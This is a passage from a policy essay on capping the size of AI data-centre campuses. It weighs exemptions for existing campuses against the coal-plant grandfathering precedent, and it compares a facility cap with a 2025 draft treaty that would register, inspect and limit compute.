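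The value of an exemption to a campus's owner depends on how much the owner gains from having a single large site. If one 1,000-megawatt campus is worth no more than two 500-megawatt ones, perhaps because it mainly answers users' requests, which separate sites can handle, then without an exemption the owner would lose little more than the cost of moving. If the larger campus is worth far more because it can train models that smaller sites can't, the owner would lose a great deal, but a cap on training would be meant to remove that ability. The owners with the best claim to relief would therefore be the ones whose exemptions most undermined the cap. Coal plants didn't present this problem, because the cost of fitting a scrubber to a plant had little to do with how many people its smoke harmed.

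Lawmakers could avoid the scarcity by choosing a different cap. A cap of 1,100 megawatts, just above the largest existing campus, would require no exemption and would let every company build up to the same size. The world might then have dozens of campuses as large as New Carlisle instead of one. A cap of 500 megawatts, with an exemption for the four existing campuses above that level, would limit the number of very large sites but let a few companies keep campuses of a size no competitor could have. Neither choice is clearly safer. Because the level of the cap determines which campuses need an exemption, lawmakers cannot sensibly set the limit for newcomers first and decide how to treat incumbents later.

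### Harm that adds up and harm that doesn't

The harm from sulfur dioxide grows with the number of tons emitted. If Congress exempted a tenth of the country's emissions from a rule, it lost only very roughly a tenth of the benefit. Some reasons for capping AI campuses involve similar harms. A campus's water use and its strain on the local grid grow in proportion to its size, and exempting a campus in Texas does not reduce the benefit of limiting another in Indiana.

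A cap meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model is different, because one such model might be enough to defeat its purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that each exempt campus has a 5 percent chance each year of producing such a model, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance of at least one dangerous model is 40 percent with one exempt campus, 64 percent with two, 79 percent with three and 87 percent with four. The first exemption adds the most risk and each later one adds less. This also creates a political difficulty, because a company asking for the second exemption can correctly say that it would add less risk than the first.

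Shavell's test leads to a different result for this kind of harm. Replacing the old scrubber had little benefit because it already prevented most of the harm. But once all the other large campuses have shrunk, shrinking the last one may provide most of the law's benefit.

The owners' best reply is that their campuses have been running without a catastrophe. This is some evidence that the campuses are safe with today's methods, but weaker evidence that they will be safe in several years, when better software will let them train much more capable models. An exemption based on present safety would need a way to respond to such improvements, and the coal exemption had no comparable provision.

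### A few sites to watch

EPA had to police more than a thousand coal-fired units, whereas a regulator enforcing a 500-megawatt cap would have four exempt campuses to oversee. Large AI data centres are also hard to conceal. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, around a hundredth the size of the largest campuses.

With so few sites, regulators could supervise each one closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. A regulator could afford something similar for four campuses, or for forty. The possibility of close supervision is the best reason to think that an AI exemption would not repeat the coal experience, in which owners rebuilt plants for years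 before anyone noticed. The small number of sites also removes one argument for a simple, unlimited exemption, which is that it would save administrative costs. Shavell allows that such savings could in principle justify exempting old power plants forever, though he doubts it. For a handful of campuses, the savings would be tiny.

Having only a few exempt campuses would make them easier to monitor, but a government could still find it hard to punish violations, because each campus would belong to one of the world's richest companies and might matter to national security. The Department of Energy kept some coal plants open past their closing dates even though they were much less valuable than these campuses.

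The small number of sites makes it practical to pay owners instead of exempting them. The four campuses together exceed a 500-megawatt cap by about 1,440 megawatts. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, that excess capacity cost about $54 billion to build, or about $17 billion without the chips, which the owners could keep and use elsewhere. Covering lost profits could make the payment much larger. But Kaplow points out that cash, unlike other forms of relief, doesn't let the old, harmful investment continue. Payment would still encourage overbuilding if developers expected it, so it would have to exclude anything built after an early cut-off date.

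### Exemptions in a treaty

Exempting existing campuses could be a serious obstacle to a treaty, even if it is manageable within one country. All four campuses above 500 megawatts are in the United States. A treaty that exempted them and capped all other campuses at 500 megawatts would preserve an American advantage that other countries could never lawfully match. China would have good reason to refuse, or to demand time to finish its own campuses. Each government would then have a reason to delay the cut-off until its own projects were running.

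The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that countries can agree to give up existing equipment, but also that one exemption can lead to others. The treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, which it listed by name, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for limits below what countries already possess. But Japan insisted on keeping the Mutsu, a battleship it had just completed. In return, the United States kept two battleships it would otherwise have scrapped, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones.

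The negotiators still reached an agreement, which might have failed if Japan had lost the *Mutsu*. *Grandfathering* makes the same point about environmental negotiations in general. In a treaty on AI, though, an exemption that persuades the United States to negotiate could deter China. Exempting an equal amount of computing in each country would be more acceptable to both, but it would let the country with less build more.

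### The draft agreement of 2025

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes nearly the opposite approach to a facility cap with exemptions. Scher and colleagues set no limit on the size of a site, but they would bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under supervision within 120 days, including those already running. Owners would keep their existing chips, but no existing cluster would be exempt from the rules on where it may operate and what it may do.

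Each country would have to declare its clusters to a shared technical body and provide a register of their locations, chips and connections, with serial numbers where available. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner could not write off chips on paper and use them elsewhere.

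A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned, as long as inspectors could monitor it. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move its chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The technical body could also require a country to consolidate further if its chips were in too many places to monitor. So the draft might make some campuses bigger. Scher and colleagues want the chips concentrated because a few large sites are easier to monitor and, if a country breaks the agreement, easier for others to disable.

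| | Facility cap with an exemption | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing large campus | May stay above the cap | May stay, under monitoring |
| Existing small cluster | Unaffected | May have to move if above 16 H100-equivalents |
| New large campus | Forbidden | Allowed, under monitoring |
| Large training runs | Allowed on an exempt campus | Forbidden above 10^24 operations, with limited exceptions |
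| Running existing models | Allowed | Allowed, if inspectors can verify the use |
| New chips | Depends on the replacement rule | Allowed, but tracked, and total production may be limited |

The draft contains an exemption with a modification rule, but it applies to AI models instead of buildings. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the treaty would permit. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them, partly because many are already public and impossible to recall. But any further training of an old model could use at most 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for a new one. This limit is much easier to apply than EPA's test for routine repairs, because it is a single number and doesn't depend on the owner's purpose.

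This is a better way to divide the old from the new in a law meant to prevent dangerous training. It lets owners keep their durable investments but restricts what they do with them, which is close to the line Shavell's reasoning suggests. It also treats a new campus in China and an old one in Texas alike, so neither country gains from having built first.

The cost to owners could still be very large. A company that bought chips to train frontier models would keep the chips but lose the use it had bought them for. The draft's commentary mentions that the US government could use eminent domain to take private property, with compensation, and bring chips into central facilities. But the draft leaves most chips with their owners and does not promise to pay for their lost uses.

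The draft treaty also requires far more intrusive inspection than a cap on power, which a regulator could largely enforce with electricity meters. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use of existing models, and where they could not, the owner would have to switch off the chips. Aarne and colleagues (2024), whom Scher and colleagues cite, estimated that on-chip monitoring able to withstand covert tampering by governments would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the treaty would depend on governments letting foreign inspectors in.
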